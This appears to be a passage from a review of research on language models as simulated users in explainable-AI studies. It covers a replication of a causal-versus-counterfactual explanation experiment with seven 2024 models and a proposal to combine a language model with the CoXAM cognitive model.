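Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2023 study of explanations by Celar and Byrne. In that study, an app judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Some participants saw causal explanations, which state what led to the result, and others saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed it. Participants rated the explanations for 16 cases, then predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations and reported their confidence.

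The researchers gave the same tasks to seven language models from 2024: two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, two Mistral models and GPT-4o mini. They then ran the original study's nine statistical tests, which examined how familiarity, type of explanation and their combination affected ratings, predictions and confidence. The best two models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched the human conclusions on six of the nine tests. Qwen 2 72B matched all the conclusions about predictions. All seven models did worst on confidence.

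The best model's six matches out of nine may partly reflect chance. If each test were a coin flip, a given model would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and the best of seven models would usually do so. The actual standard was stricter, because the averages also had to point in the same direction, but Bombassei De Bona and colleagues do not report how often a match would happen by chance. They acknowledge that the original study may also have been in the models' training data.

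Qwen responded to the experimental conditions in the same direction as people, but its accuracy in predicting the app's output differed from theirs, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals. A designer could perhaps use such a model to rank two explanations, but not to estimate how many users would make mistakes. Wang and Hu found a similar weakness when they tested language models on reliance.

The models also reproduced the variety among people poorly. The researchers either treated each run of a model as a separate participant or averaged several runs to make one participant. Averaging brought the conclusions closer to the human ones in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. This suggests that the differences between runs were mostly noise and did not resemble the differences between people. Designers also can't use averages to work out what share of users will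 ignore an explanation.

Giving the models a memory of earlier cases generally improved their agreement with people, but also made their results more variable. The study compares overall averages, so it does not show whether the models improved from case to case at the same rate as people. The card-sorting and slot-machine results give reason to doubt that they would.

All these models date from 2024. Current ones are far more capable, but they may not be better simulated users. In the CoAX study's forest task, people did far worse with importance bars than with signed bars, apparently because they didn't realise that every importance bar supports the AI's label. A strong model might infer this and get nearly everything right in both formats. The forest task would therefore be a good test for current models. It could also be used to test models from 2024, whose training data can't include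 the results because the study came out in 2026.

### Adding a language model to a cognitive model

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues call language models promising but object to using them alone as simulated users. Such a model can reproduce what people do, but it has no explicit component for memory, attention or effort that a researcher can adjust. To simulate a hurried reader in CoXAM, a researcher raises the penalty for each second spent and can trace how the simulated reader then uses fewer attributes and less evidence and makes more mistakes. With a language model, the researcher can write "you are in a hurry" in the prompt, but the size of the effect is not fixed and the instruction may change other things too.

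They also object to relying on a language model's account of its own reasoning. A model simulating a particular person may describe plausible steps, but nobody can check that those steps produced the answer.

This objection is about understanding and control more than accuracy. It would not matter to a designer who only wanted to know which of two explanations people will use better, as long as the language model ranked them reliably. It matters more when the designer needs to know what to fix. CoXAM's adjustable parts help with that only if they correspond to real differences between people, which the CoXAM studies have not yet shown.

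Bin Rawshan and colleagues propose putting a language model inside CoXAM's controller, the part that chooses a strategy, much as the earlier system Chartist does for people reading charts. The controller now learns what to expect from four other datasets. A language model could supply broader knowledge, such as which strategies people usually try first on a decision tree. CoXAM's equations for memory and evidence would still produce the answer and response time.

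They suggest that a language model could also translate written explanations into the attributes and rules that CoXAM needs. Given the explanation that a wine is Type 2 mainly because of its high alcohol content, the language model would give CoXAM the attribute, the direction and perhaps a rough weight. CoXAM could then simulate readers of the written explanations that it cannot handle now.

However, a good language model would correctly translate sentences that people misread, such as the instructions in the pilot for Chen and colleagues' furniture study. Every simulated user would then start with the right interpretation, and the designer would not learn that the wording was the problem. The model would also have to make people's mistakes, and researchers could train it to do so using volunteers' accounts, in their own words, of what an explanation means.
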